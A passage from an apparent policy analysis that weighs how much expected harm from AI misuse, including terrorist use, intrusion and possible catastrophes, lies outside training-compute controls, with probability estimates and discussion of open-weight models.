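Terrorists' past behavior suggests that they will use ordinary models. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that many feared uses of new technology remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly predicts that extremists will exploit AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with effects that build up gradually. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports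 that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, already uses AI in combat and daily operations. Juelich also co-wrote the pre-mortem.

This evidence raises the outside share in two ways. If terrorists prefer simple tools, an extreme catastrophe is less likely, which gives everyday harm more weight. And if they do cause one, they are more likely to have used a model that anyone could download. But the record consists mostly of groups that wanted publicity or territory, so it is weak evidence about a rare individual who wants to kill as many people as possible.

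### Is most of the harm out of reach?

The argument that most expected harm lies outside training-compute controls assumes that everyday misuse outweighs rare catastrophes. We can roughly observe everyday harm, and no $100 trillion AI catastrophe has happened yet, but that absence is very weak evidence that the risk is low. If the true probability were 1% a year, there would still be a 97% chance of getting through three years without a catastrophe, and a 37% chance of getting through a century. We therefore can't tell from experience whether the risk is low enough to put the outside share at 83% or high enough to put it at 5%. Anyone who accepts the assumption is relying on a judgment, which may be reasonable, rather than a measurement of what attackers can and want to do.

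The argument also holds only if training controls adopted now would make little difference to the harm. This is right for phishing, ordinary fraud and fake images, because existing models are good enough, but it is less convincing for intrusion. In Anterola and colleagues' model, the ability to complete a network attack adds $18 billion a year to the $49.9 billion that weaker models add. Controls could still affect how soon the next such ability becomes available to everyone.

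Even a weak control could be valuable against catastrophes. Suppose the yearly probability of a catastrophe is 1% and a control reduces it by a tenth. That prevents $100 billion in expected harm a year, twice as much as ending all the everyday misuse in the example. If the probability is 0.01%, the same control prevents only $1 billion, and better payment checks might do more. A government can't decide where to spend its effort from the share of harm outside training-compute controls alone, because that share doesn't reflect how well each control works or what it costs.

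The size of the reduction is open to dispute. According to a comment in the expert survey, compute governance, capability thresholds and tests before release would make extreme events less likely, but substantial risk would remain as models spread. That seems right, because current laws mostly require assessments and reports.

The last premise, that nobody can recall a released model, is true, but it supports the conclusion only for harms that released models can already cause. These harms include nearly all everyday misuse. It is unknown whether they include a biological catastrophe, because the best laboratory evidence comes from 2025 models.

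The controls also cover less of the expected harm over time. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so a catastrophe that requires a closed model today may be possible with a downloaded one next year. Its expected harm is then permanently outside the controls, even if its probability hasn't changed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of policies on open-weight models, finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when developers should publish an advanced model's weights, and proposes making the degree of openness depend on a rigorous risk assessment. If governments applied that requirement to models above their training thresholds, the controls could cover some of this harm for longer. They would still miss a dangerous model whose training stayed below the threshold.
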